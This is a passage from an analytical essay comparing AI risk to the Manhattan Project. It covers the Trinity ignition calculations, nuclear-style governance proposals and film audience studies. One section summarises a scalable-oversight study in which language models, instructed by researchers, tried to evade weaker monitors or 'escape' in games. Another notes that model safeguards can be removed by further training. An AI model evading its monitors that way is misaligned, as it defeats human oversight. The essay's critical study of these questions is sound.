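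LA-602 came a year after Trinity, so it can't show exactly what the scientists knew at the time of the test. Bethe said that Konopinski had settled the question at Los Alamos beforehand. Teller was less emphatic, writing to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the scientists had then extrapolated further from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe to explode, which gave him a reason to make the earlier uncertainty sound larger. Neither account fits *Oppenheimer* very well, since both describe a question that calculation had largely answered before the test.

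### Compton's three in a million

The figure of three in a million that people attach to this story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her version, as described in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should continue only if the calculated chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate was lower than that. The figure was therefore a limit on the risk he would accept, not a measurement of the risk.

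Later writers disagree on the number. Horgan's article gives one in three million, about a tenth as large. The paper behind Tegmark's proposal gives three in 100,000, ten times as large, and calls the story apocryphal.

Bethe denied that anyone could have calculated such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s, after an alarmist article had revived Buck's story. He thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. Her article is also suspect because, as Nautilus points out, many of her quotations repeat almost word for word what Compton had written in his 1956 memoir, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. But Compton may really have believed a chance remained. According to Bethe, he never saw the calculations that had satisfied everyone else.

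Bethe seems right that nobody calculated a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. LA-602 calculates a ratio of energies, and there is no way to convert a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability. If the physics is right, the air does not burn, however often someone repeats the test.

The remaining chance is that the physics was wrong. Bethe was more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. The overall risk is roughly the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does. If there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that the physicists had made such a mistake, and a 1-in-100 chance that the air would burn if they had, the risk would be 1 in 100,000, which is above Compton's supposed limit. Both inputs are guesses, and so is the answer. Percy Bridgman,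 a Nobel laureate who worked on high-pressure physics, made a similar objection before the 1946 tests at Bikini, which were to include an underwater explosion. He admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, but doubted that anyone had "imagination enough" to foresee what might happen so far into new territory.

### What estimates of AI catastrophe lack

The physicists had equations for how hot matter gains and loses energy, and they had measured many of the quantities in them. They also had a bounding argument, in which they replaced each unknown with a value worse than the true one could be. If the result was still safe, they didn't need to know the true values, so LA-602 could reach a firm conclusion even though no one had measured how nitrogen nuclei react with each other.

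AI has no equivalent to those equations or to the comet's orbit, and a bounding argument doesn't help much either. If you assume the worst, that an advanced AI is far more capable than its overseers and determined to escape them, you should expect it to succeed. This shows that the danger is possible, but not how likely anyone is to build such a system.

The scientists' 1942 disagreement also ended quickly, because Bethe could show Teller which of his assumptions were unjustified. AI specialists still disagree, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that some think loss of control is implausible while others think it is likely.

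One way to rely less on intuition is to ask how similar events have turned out. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several groups of comparable cases, including the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. The starting estimate for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the group and how one interprets it. Freitas-Groff reasonably concluded that the risk is not so far-fetched that people can ignore it, and that most of the comparisons don't support odds of extinction above one half. But someone still has to choose the comparison, and the estimate depends largely on that choice, whereas the estimate for the bomb could rely on measurement.

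### The Compton constant

Tegmark thinks AI companies should have to calculate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence before they build one. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant". PC Gamer reports that Tegmark put the danger from such a system at 90% after doing calculations of this kind. He also wants companies to agree on a standard way of calculating the constant, because he expects shared figures to create political pressure for safety rules.

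The paper studies oversight, in which a weaker AI system that people trust watches over a stronger one that they don't. The researchers had language models play four games, each with one side trying to get away with something and the other trying to catch it. They rated the players as chess federations do, and estimated how well oversight would work as the gap in ability grew. They also considered chains of oversight, in which each system helps check a somewhat stronger one, which then helps check the next.

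A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to score about 10 points out of 11. With a gap of that size, oversight succeeded between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three of the games. In the fourth, a debate before a judge, it succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the judge had guessed at random. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

Failure rates of around 90% in three games look a lot like Tegmark's figure. However, Engels and colleagues do not present them as the Compton constant. They say that an estimate of the real danger would have to come from more realistic tests, and offer their method as a first step. The results depend on several assumptions:

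- The stronger system is trying to defeat its overseer. In the experiments it did so because the researchers told it to.
- Skill at each game keeps rising in a straight line with general ability, well beyond the models that the researchers tested.
- The links in a chain of oversight are independent, so one failure does not make the next more or less likely.
- Success in a game tells us something about success in the world. In one of the games, a language model acting as narrator decided whether the AI had escaped.

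Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The first assumption matters most for the 90% figure. If the modelling is sound, the figure estimates how often oversight would fail against an AI that is trying to escape. To get the chance of losing control, one would also need the chance that a superintelligence would try, which the games don't measure. Tegmark may well think a superintelligence would almost certainly try, but relying on that view brings judgement back into a number that was supposed to replace it.

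Calling the figure a constant is also unfortunate, because it would differ between AI systems and change with every new safeguard. The chance of losing control of an AI depends on how its makers train it, what access they give it and how closely they watch it. How readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, by contrast, is a fact about nature, and it was the same for Bethe as for Heisenberg. A company that calculates its own constant can also choose favourable assumptions, so outsiders would need to see the working. They could not do so with LA-602, which stayed classified until 1973.

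There is still a good case for asking AI companies to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators set numerical safety targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors, such as less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. Those industries can test parts and count accidents, so their figures are much better than any AI companies could offer at present. But a company required to publish an estimate would also have to publish the assumptions behind it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller stated their assumptions openly enough for later physicists to see what the argument depended on.

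### More than one test

The Trinity test in Oppenheimer is a poor analogy for when people would learn whether AI is safe. In the film, everyone knows within seconds of the flash that the world has survived. A company that releases an advanced AI system without incident learns much less. The system might behave well because it is safe, because it has not yet had an opportunity to do harm, or because it is waiting for a better one. The next system will be more capable, so the company will have to ask again whether it is safe.

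Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated risks. If the chance of permanently losing control is *p* on each occasion, the chance of still having control after *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10% risk each time, the chance of keeping control falls below one half by the seventh occasion. At 1%, that takes 69 occasions, and at three in a million, about 231,000. So a risk that seems tolerable for a single test can be intolerable for an industry that releases new models every few months. The formula assumes a constant risk, but better safeguards could lower it and greater capabilities could raise it.

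The film's last scene is a better analogy for AI, because the chain reaction that Oppenheimer tells Einstein they started is the arms race. In a March 1959 speech, the real Compton also compared the arms race to a reaction in which each stage releases more energy than the one before. No physicist could calculate whether that reaction would die out, because it depended on what governments did. Teller had made a similar point to Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, saying its danger lay "in human behavior".

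### Who may accept the risk

The ignition story does help with the question of who gets to decide. A handful of physicists judged a risk to everyone alive and told almost nobody. In *The Doomsday Machine*, the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg wrote that there was no evidence that the scientists had ever raised the matter with civilian officials. Hitler did hear about a version of the danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and got no clear answer. Nautilus recounts that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling an Earth turned into a glowing star, though this was not why the German project stalled.

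The physicists can say in their defence that the danger turned out not to exist, but AI developers cannot say that yet, and some of them give estimates far above the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Engels and colleagues cite a figure of 10% to 20% from Dario Amodei, the lower end of which is more than 30,000 times that limit. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks reported by Fortune (2025), that even a 1% chance of extinction is "not acceptable". His standard excludes the level of risk Amodei estimates but does not exclude risks thousands of times greater than Compton's limit. Nobody has asked the public to choose between these limits, although everyone would bear the consequences.

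Compton had a better claim than Hinton to the excuse that somebody else would have done the work, because Compton's rival was Hitler. Yet according to Buck, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. His position was easier in one respect than that of a company that fears its own AI, because the company has no calculation of the danger to send to its rivals. If the Manhattan Project's calculation had shown that the air would burn, German physicists could have checked it and would have had as much reason to stop as the Americans. The film's Einstein understands this when he tells Oppenheimer to share the finding with the Germans.

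## 2024–2026: the bomb comparison enters government policy

In 2023 the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" usually referred to scientists, but by October 2025 it had also been applied to President Donald Trump. *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (Klare, 2025) likened his approach to AI to the decision at Los Alamos to speed up work on the bomb after Germany had surrendered. By then American officials were also comparing AI to the bomb, but they admired the Manhattan Project as a success and wanted to repeat it.

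### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most ambitious proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which called for the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also called for the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first.

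The commissioners' goal was much vaguer than a bomb. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, and added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part roughly matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second describes superintelligence, which would be harder to build and more dangerous. Tong and Martina (2024) noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission also offered no specific investment strategy.

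The commissioners also did not specify who would own the AGI. Companies did much of the work in the original Manhattan Project. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the reactors, the plutonium and the bombs. A company that builds AGI under an ordinary contract might expect to keep and sell it.

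Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the comparison three weeks into his job. On 24 February 2025, outside Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, he called AI "the next Manhattan Project". Laskey reports in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* that he credited the bomb with ending the Second World War and preparing America to win the Cold War, and said it would be "equally harrowing" to come second in AI. Four days later he spoke at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. Nashville radio station WPLN quotes him as saying, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2."

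Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes a one-day event at which scientists from nine national laboratories tried out the leading AI models on research problems. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman stood beside Energy Secretary Wright at the news conference.

Wright leaves out that Germany had dropped out of the race well before the end, and that coming first gave America a monopoly for only four years. A lead in superintelligence might be worth far more, but the history of the bomb does not support that forecast.

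The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people who are uncertain about the present use historical comparisons whose reassuring endings they leave unstated. One of his examples is the nuclear arms race, which ended reassuringly because governments managed it and the West "won the Cold War". Wright's version of the nuclear comparison is also comforting.

Trump's November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) cites the Apollo Program as the inspiration instead. The order tells the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for researchers. It gave Energy Secretary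 Chris Wright 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform to address, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

This is not the programme the commission wanted. The order does not mention AGI, and it depends on whatever money is available. Scientific American pointed out that it came without a defined budget, after massive cuts to federal research grants. That same month, the commission asked Congress for a new initiative in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

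### How nuclear control works

People who want to restrain AI look to a different part of nuclear history, international oversight. In 2025 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis answered by calling for an international institution to govern AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a guide. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the exchange and argue against the idea in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

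Sam Altman and others at OpenAI had also proposed an agency on the scale of the IAEA. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) name António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as another proponent. They also say Altman suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants.

When asked about a scientist's conscience, Hassabis responded by calling for an institution, much as Oppenheimer did in 1946. But the IAEA, founded in 1957, is far weaker than the authority Oppenheimer's board proposed, because it mostly inspects plants it does not own.

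Inspection can work because bombs need one of two scarce materials, highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with about 3% to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Raising the percentage usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and bomb makers then have to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Either route takes a large industrial plant, which is expensive and hard to hide.

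Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and have agreed to let the IAEA verify that they comply. Each government declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, check the records, seal containers, install cameras and swab surfaces for particles that might reveal secret enrichment. They aim to detect in time if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the agency defines as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Supplier countries also restrict exports of nuclear material and equipment, and Horowitz and Kahn call the whole arrangement "essentially an export cartel".

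Inspectors can report a violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but cannot stop it, so governments have to decide what to do next. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have made them.

Klyman and Piliero attribute this success partly to a sharp line between civil and military uses, since a country can run power plants without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. But France separates plutonium to make fuel for power stations, so they go too far when they say neither process has a peaceful purpose. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it to bomb grade, and Oppenheimer's board distrusted inspection because civil and military uses overlap in this way. Governments have never been able to separate the two completely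 in nuclear technology, and separating them is even harder in AI.

### The same controls applied to AI

Each feature that makes nuclear control possible has some counterpart in AI, but several of the counterparts are poor ones.

| In nuclear control | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Factories keep making more, and most buyers want them for ordinary work |
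| Large, visible plants | Data centres that train the biggest models | Outsiders can see the building but not what its computers are doing |
| Warheads | Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
| Government ownership of weapons | Private companies | Owners want to sell the product |
| A few civil uses | Almost any work done on a computer | Strict limits would cost far more people something |
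| No sales to the public | Public release | Millions of people can use a model within days |

Chips are the best candidate for an ingredient of AI that governments could control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production, and America's Nvidia dominates design. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of it.

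Horowitz and Kahn do not think this is enough. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and they expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. These are good reasons to expect export controls to leak and weaken over time, but less convincing reasons to abandon them. Nuclear controls leak too, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls provide a window of time.

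AI would be harder to inspect than uranium. If inspectors find uranium enriched to 90% in a country that has declared none, they know something is wrong. But the same chips can train a dangerous model one week and answer homework questions the next, so inspectors would need to know what programs a company runs, not just how many chips it has. Another AI Frontiers article accepts this and proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies, without waiting for technology that makes cheating impossible. That might work, but each government would have to let its rival's auditors, or auditors both governments trusted, into its most valuable companies.

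The biggest difference is how easily a model can be copied. A country that helps another build a bomb has to move reactors, centrifuges, fuel or scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies watch for that. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. A nuclear-style rule would therefore have to take effect before or during training, and the company would then have to protect the finished weights from theft. Chips still matter after that, since running thousands of copies takes a lot of computing power, but a thief with modest aims may need only a few copies.

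Private ownership makes the problem worse. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Most of those companies make money by letting people use their models. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who say the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. The bomb had no ordinary customers whose interests governments had to weigh. A model that helps chemists design medicines may also help a terrorist make a poison, and developers cannot simply switch off one use and keep the other.

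Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a single crude bomb changes how every other government treats its owner, while AI is more like engines or electricity because its value rises gradually as it improves. They allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven".

Most of the dispute falls under that exception. People who compare AI to the bomb usually have superintelligence in mind, while Horowitz and Kahn are mainly describing AI as businesses and armies use it now. The two groups disagree about what AI will become, and comparing chips with uranium can't settle that. Horowitz and Kahn's practical objections, however, apply whatever AI becomes. A superintelligence that someone could copy would be harder to contain than a bomb, and failing to contain it would be worse.

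### The electrical grid and nuclear winter

The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina were criticising proposals for an AI Manhattan Project around 2019, years before the commission made one. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, argue that the wartime project succeeded because of an unusual set of circumstances:

- Physicists had worked out the basic science before the project began, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence.
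- The goal was clear, and after the Trinity test everyone on the project knew they had reached it. AI researchers do not agree on how to recognise AGI.
- Many of the world's best physicists had fled to America, where the government could put them to work in secret on a single task. AI researchers work for competing businesses.
- The project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in today's money, and no AI project came close.
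- The scientists were terrified that Hitler would get the bomb first.

One objection to the comparison, about money, is out of date. By 2025 several technology companies were each spending more than $30 billion a year, largely on data centres. This spending also weakens the case for a government programme, since private investors are already paying for a crash effort.

Martin and Halina thought it was risky to invest heavily in a field without settled scientific principles. Companies nevertheless made AI far more capable by training larger models on more data, without a theory of intelligence. But AI developers still lack such a theory, so they cannot settle their fears about safety with a calculation, the way Bethe did.

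The other three differences have held up better. The commission's muddled definition of AGI is a good example of the unclear goal. As for fear, Martin and Halina did not think concerns about AI matched the threat of Nazism, and Wright tries to supply this missing urgency when he talks about coming second to China.

Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid. The grid grew piece by piece, starting in the private sector, while people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The comparison is a good description of how AI has spread through the economy, but it is much less helpful on existential risk, because a grid has no goals of its own and cannot design a better grid.

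Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail in countries that no bomb has hit. According to *Today's AI Threat*, a summary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, they expect AI to cause similarly uncertain chains of disruption. Their examples are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that leave people without a shared sense of reality.

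They also worry that people who picture a single, total catastrophe will repeat the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. This is a fair criticism of Wright, who describes a race with one winner. But a gradual catastrophe is not necessarily smaller, since famine after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions. Nuclear winter also tells us little about losing control of an AI system, because an AI system, unlike smoke, could resist attempts to stop it.

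### Private owners and single decision-makers

In September 2026 the business professor Scott Galloway asked in *Oppenheimer, Inc* whether America in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from the venture capital firm Sequoia and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. Galloway (2026) does not answer the question, but Congress did with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which made the government the sole owner of material for bombs and of nearly all the plants that produced it.

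Galloway complains that a few people are getting extraordinarily rich from AI while the public bears the risks. He is scathing about founders who call for restraint after becoming billionaires, and compares them to Dr. Frankenstein asking for help with his monster while he makes new ones.

Six months earlier, Torenberg had also imagined a privately owned bomb, but to defend the elected government's right to decide how the military uses AI. Galloway wants the government to protect the public from the companies. Both rely on readers finding a private bomb absurd, yet they could easily disagree. If the government took AI from the companies to use it freely in war, it would satisfy Torenberg's principle without making the public Galloway wants to protect any safer.

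Galloway's joke works because Procter & Gamble has no use for a nuclear weapon. The company does have many uses for AI, and Galloway himself cites a medical one. The Cleveland Clinic used AI to detect sepsis earlier, which helped reduce its death rate from the condition by 41%. He therefore wants to regulate AI rather than stop it. For that purpose, 1954 is a better precedent than 1946, because in 1954 Congress began to let private companies own reactors under government licence. Altman's suggestion of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI also fits this history of reactor licensing, which has little to do with Oppenheimer.

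Rebecca Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she also gives one of the best arguments for keeping part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons thinks the heads of leading AI companies hold similarly concentrated power, because their decisions to release models could eventually harm millions of people. She notes that a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, when other people misuse it.

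She notes that many people already object to the president's power. Members of Congress have proposed limiting it when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, most Americans are uncomfortable with it in polls, and some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision.

This part of the comparison does well on Bartha's test, which is whether the connection that matters in the source could also hold in the target. When one person can endanger millions without anyone's consent, nobody can correct that person's mistake, whether the danger comes from uranium or software. The differences mostly make the problem easier to fix for AI. A president may have only minutes to respond to an attack, and getting a second opinion uses up some of that time, but a company takes months to prepare a new model, which leaves ample time for an outside body to examine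 it.

Company heads also answer to directors, investors and courts, so Gibbons's comparison fits some of them better than others. The importance of having one person decide depends on whether any of these can overrule the chief executive in practice.

### What scientists can refuse

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, argues that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence scientists have, and that a profound moral and political responsibility comes with it.

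Martin and Halina draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. The one strong similarity they find between AI and the Manhattan Project is that technical experts have little say over how others use what they make. Their example is the group of Chicago scientists who foresaw the arms race but could not change the decision to bomb Japan.

The timing of the scientists' influence helps reconcile these lessons. The government needed them until the Trinity test and much less afterwards, once it had a working design. Even before the test, one person's refusal achieved little. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on principle, and the work continued without him. An earlier Common Dreams essay, which opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, quotes him on the scientists' collective failure. A researcher who resigns from an AI company can speak more freely than Rotblat could, but competitors will carry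 on. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have understood this, since they asked for a coordinated slowdown.

In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), law professor Roberto Tallarita uses Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why physicists kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found their reasons "eerily similar" to those of AI developers, and concluded that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is possible.

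This is a sensible use of the Manhattan Project, because it compares one group of people with another. It is weaker as a prediction, since Tallarita chose a case in which the builders succeeded. There are other precedents, because governments have sometimes given up dangerous technologies they knew how to make. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, although the Soviet Union still had one. That was probably easier because the United States already had nuclear weapons, so it does not show that anyone would give up superintelligence.

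### Which policies need the comparison

The commission's crash programme depends on the bomb comparison more than any other proposal here does. Justifying it requires a rival who is likely to succeed first, an advantage that lasts, and confidence that the winner can control what it builds. Germany was defeated before the Manhattan Project finished the bomb, and the American lead lasted four years. The project offers no evidence about whether superintelligence could be controlled, because a bomb does not act on its own. Someone could argue for the programme just as well without the comparison, using intelligence about China's AI programme and evidence that superintelligence would be decisive and controllable.

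The case for an IAEA for AI depends less on the bomb comparison. Its supporters need to show that governments can track chips and large data centres, and that inspectors can learn enough about what happens inside them. People can test these claims about AI directly. Supporters can still use nuclear history as a source of designs and a warning about how long agreement takes. Eleven years passed between the Baruch Plan and the founding of the IAEA, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came later.

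The critics' own proposals draw on precedents other than the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn would work through existing regulators and standards bodies, using the US Food and Drug Administration and the agency that coordinates international aviation as models. Klyman and Piliero want companies to assess risks before they release advanced models, as laboratories do before dangerous biological research. They also admire a US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted how ships operated without limiting shipbuilding. A similar agreement on AI could require each government to warn the other of serious accidents or very large training runs.

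These alternatives also have weaknesses. One of Klyman and Piliero's models is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Rules about behaviour are easier to agree on than rules about technology, but they can be just as hard to check. They may also do too little if the main danger is a system that escapes its makers' control, because an accident report would come too late.

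Several writers use nuclear history to reach conclusions that would stand without it. Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who writes for a conservative site, argues in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that humans should remain accountable for AI. An opinion article in Scientific American, from the other side of politics, uses Oppenheimer's warnings to argue for broad regulation by Congress that would put the communities most at risk from AI first. Both could have made their case using medicines or aircraft, whose makers already have to answer for the harm they cause. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche and the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and that this was true of nuclear weapons as well.

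Nuclear history gives some support to the case for talking to a rival. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared the technology of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI, a safety technology "that you would want your competitors to use". The example shows that two countries racing each other can both gain from preventing accidents. A method that only made AI safer would be just as easy to share. But many alignment techniques also make AI more useful, and a government that thinks it is in a race may prefer to keep those to itself.

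## What surveys and experiments show about the films' influence

Campaigners, executives and officials kept using both comparisons long after the films came out, so the comparisons were clearly useful to people who already had something to say about AI. That doesn't show whether the films changed what audiences believed. Researchers have surveyed viewers of both films about climate change and nuclear weapons, but no audience study of either film appears to have asked about AI.

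### *Don't Look Up* and opinion on the climate

Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* uses a nationally representative survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022, about four months after the film reached Netflix. About 23% of respondents had seen it. Viewers rated how easily they could picture the events taking place and themselves in the scene, and how mentally involved they had been. Merry and Payne averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 5 for *narrative transportation*, the psychological term for absorption in a story.

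Viewers who scored 4 or more for absorption in *Don't Look Up* were more concerned about climate change than people who had not seen the film. They were also more motivated to act, more supportive of government action and more confident that they could do something themselves, but no more confident that it would make a difference. The closest measure of trust in scientists was agreement that the government should follow climate scientists' recommendations. Among Republican viewers, this agreement rose with absorption.

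Viewers with middling absorption scores were less motivated than people who had never watched the film. Merry and Payne suggest that a story has to absorb people completely before they stop arguing with it. Absorption may also partly reflect what viewers already thought. Someone who worries about the climate will find it easier to become absorbed in a satire about people who don't, and strong Democrats averaged 4.08, compared with 3.37 for weak Republicans. Merry and Payne questioned people only after the film, so they could not check what viewers had believed before it.

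In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, Marshall and Lu describe a less encouraging result from a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. They work for Potential Energy, a non-profit that tests climate messages. They report that Democrats who watched the film became 1% more supportive of immediate government action, independents 9% more, and Republicans 15% less. If viewers made up the same share of this sample as of Merry and Payne's, only about 170 of them were Republicans, and sampling error could move a figure for so few people by 7 or 8 percentage points. That is more than enough to explain the change among Democrats, but probably not the one among Republicans.

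The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to. Marshall and Lu describe the average Republican viewer, while Merry and Payne's finding is about the Republicans who were most absorbed in the story. McKay's film could have put off the average Republican viewer and still pleased the most absorbed ones.

### Why comparing viewers with non-viewers misleads

People's choice of films often depends on the opinions a researcher wants to measure. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 already worry about some danger. A film about it comes out, 30 of the worried people and 10 of the others see it, and it changes nobody's mind.

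| | Saw the film | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 30 | 20 |
| Not worried | 10 | 40 |
| Share worried | 75% | 33% |

A survey could find a 42-point gap in opinion between viewers and non-viewers even if the film caused none of it, because the two groups may have disagreed beforehand. Big Think gives two real examples. *The Passion of the Christ* mostly drew people who were already strongly religious, and few Republicans went to *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's attack on President Bush. Both films mainly reinforced what their audiences already believed.

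Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding at random who watches a film. Etienne and colleagues, who studied *Oppenheimer*, cite one such experiment, in which students who watched a film about abortion became more supportive of legal abortion. Etienne's team could not assign people to see *Oppenheimer* in the cinema, so they tried to correct afterwards for differences between viewers and non-viewers.

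### *Oppenheimer* and opinion on nuclear weapons

A 2026 study used two surveys of Italians aged 18 to 64. The first questioned 1,003 people in April 2023, before Oppenheimer opened in Italy, and the second questioned a different 1,095 in September, soon after it opened. In the second survey, 214 people had seen the film, 674 planned to and 207 did not plan to. Those who had seen it were younger than those who did not plan to (38 on average, against 47), more often highly educated (51%, against 27%) and more often men.

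Etienne and colleagues compared viewers of Oppenheimer with non-viewers of similar age, education and politics. The fairest comparison was with people who still meant to see the film, because they resembled the viewers most. Viewers' support for nuclear arms control was 4% to 8% higher on a seven-point scale. The film made no consistent difference on the other questions, including those about the American nuclear weapons stationed in Italy, the spread of nuclear weapons and their use. Disarmament campaigners had hoped it would turn viewers against all three.

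Even the result on arms control is shaky. Etienne and colleagues also estimated how opinion had changed between April and September among the kind of people who went to see the film. They ran 90 slightly different versions of that analysis and found a statistically significant increase in 51 of them. They also compared the two groups who had not seen the film. Once the researchers had adjusted for background, these groups should have held similar views, but they differed on arms control in about 35% of versions. Either the adjustment had failed, or publicity about the film had influenced people who had not yet seen it.

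The increase, if real, fits the film's story. Nolan's Oppenheimer builds the bomb and later argues for arms talks, so a viewer could easily leave in favour of negotiating and still think the weapons useful. It is unknown whether any viewer applied that lesson to AI. It is also unknown how long the effect lasted, because the second survey came only a few weeks after the Italian release.

### What earlier disaster films did

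Researchers know more about *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 blockbuster in which global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on an ice age. The opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz arranged for national surveys before and after its release. In an essay also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reports that 83% of the film's viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were still more worried after he allowed for demographic and political differences. He concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale".

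By Leiserowitz's own figures, about 10% of the US population saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised national concern by only about one point. His original article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), adds that far more Americans said they were concerned about global warming than said they actively worried about it, which helps explain why they gave it such a low priority.

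Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, partly avoided the selection problem by questioning the same people before and immediately after the film. They approached filmgoers in the foyer of a cinema in Norwich, England, and 301 completed both questionnaires. Only 5% had come because they were interested in films about the climate or the environment, while most had liked the trailer.

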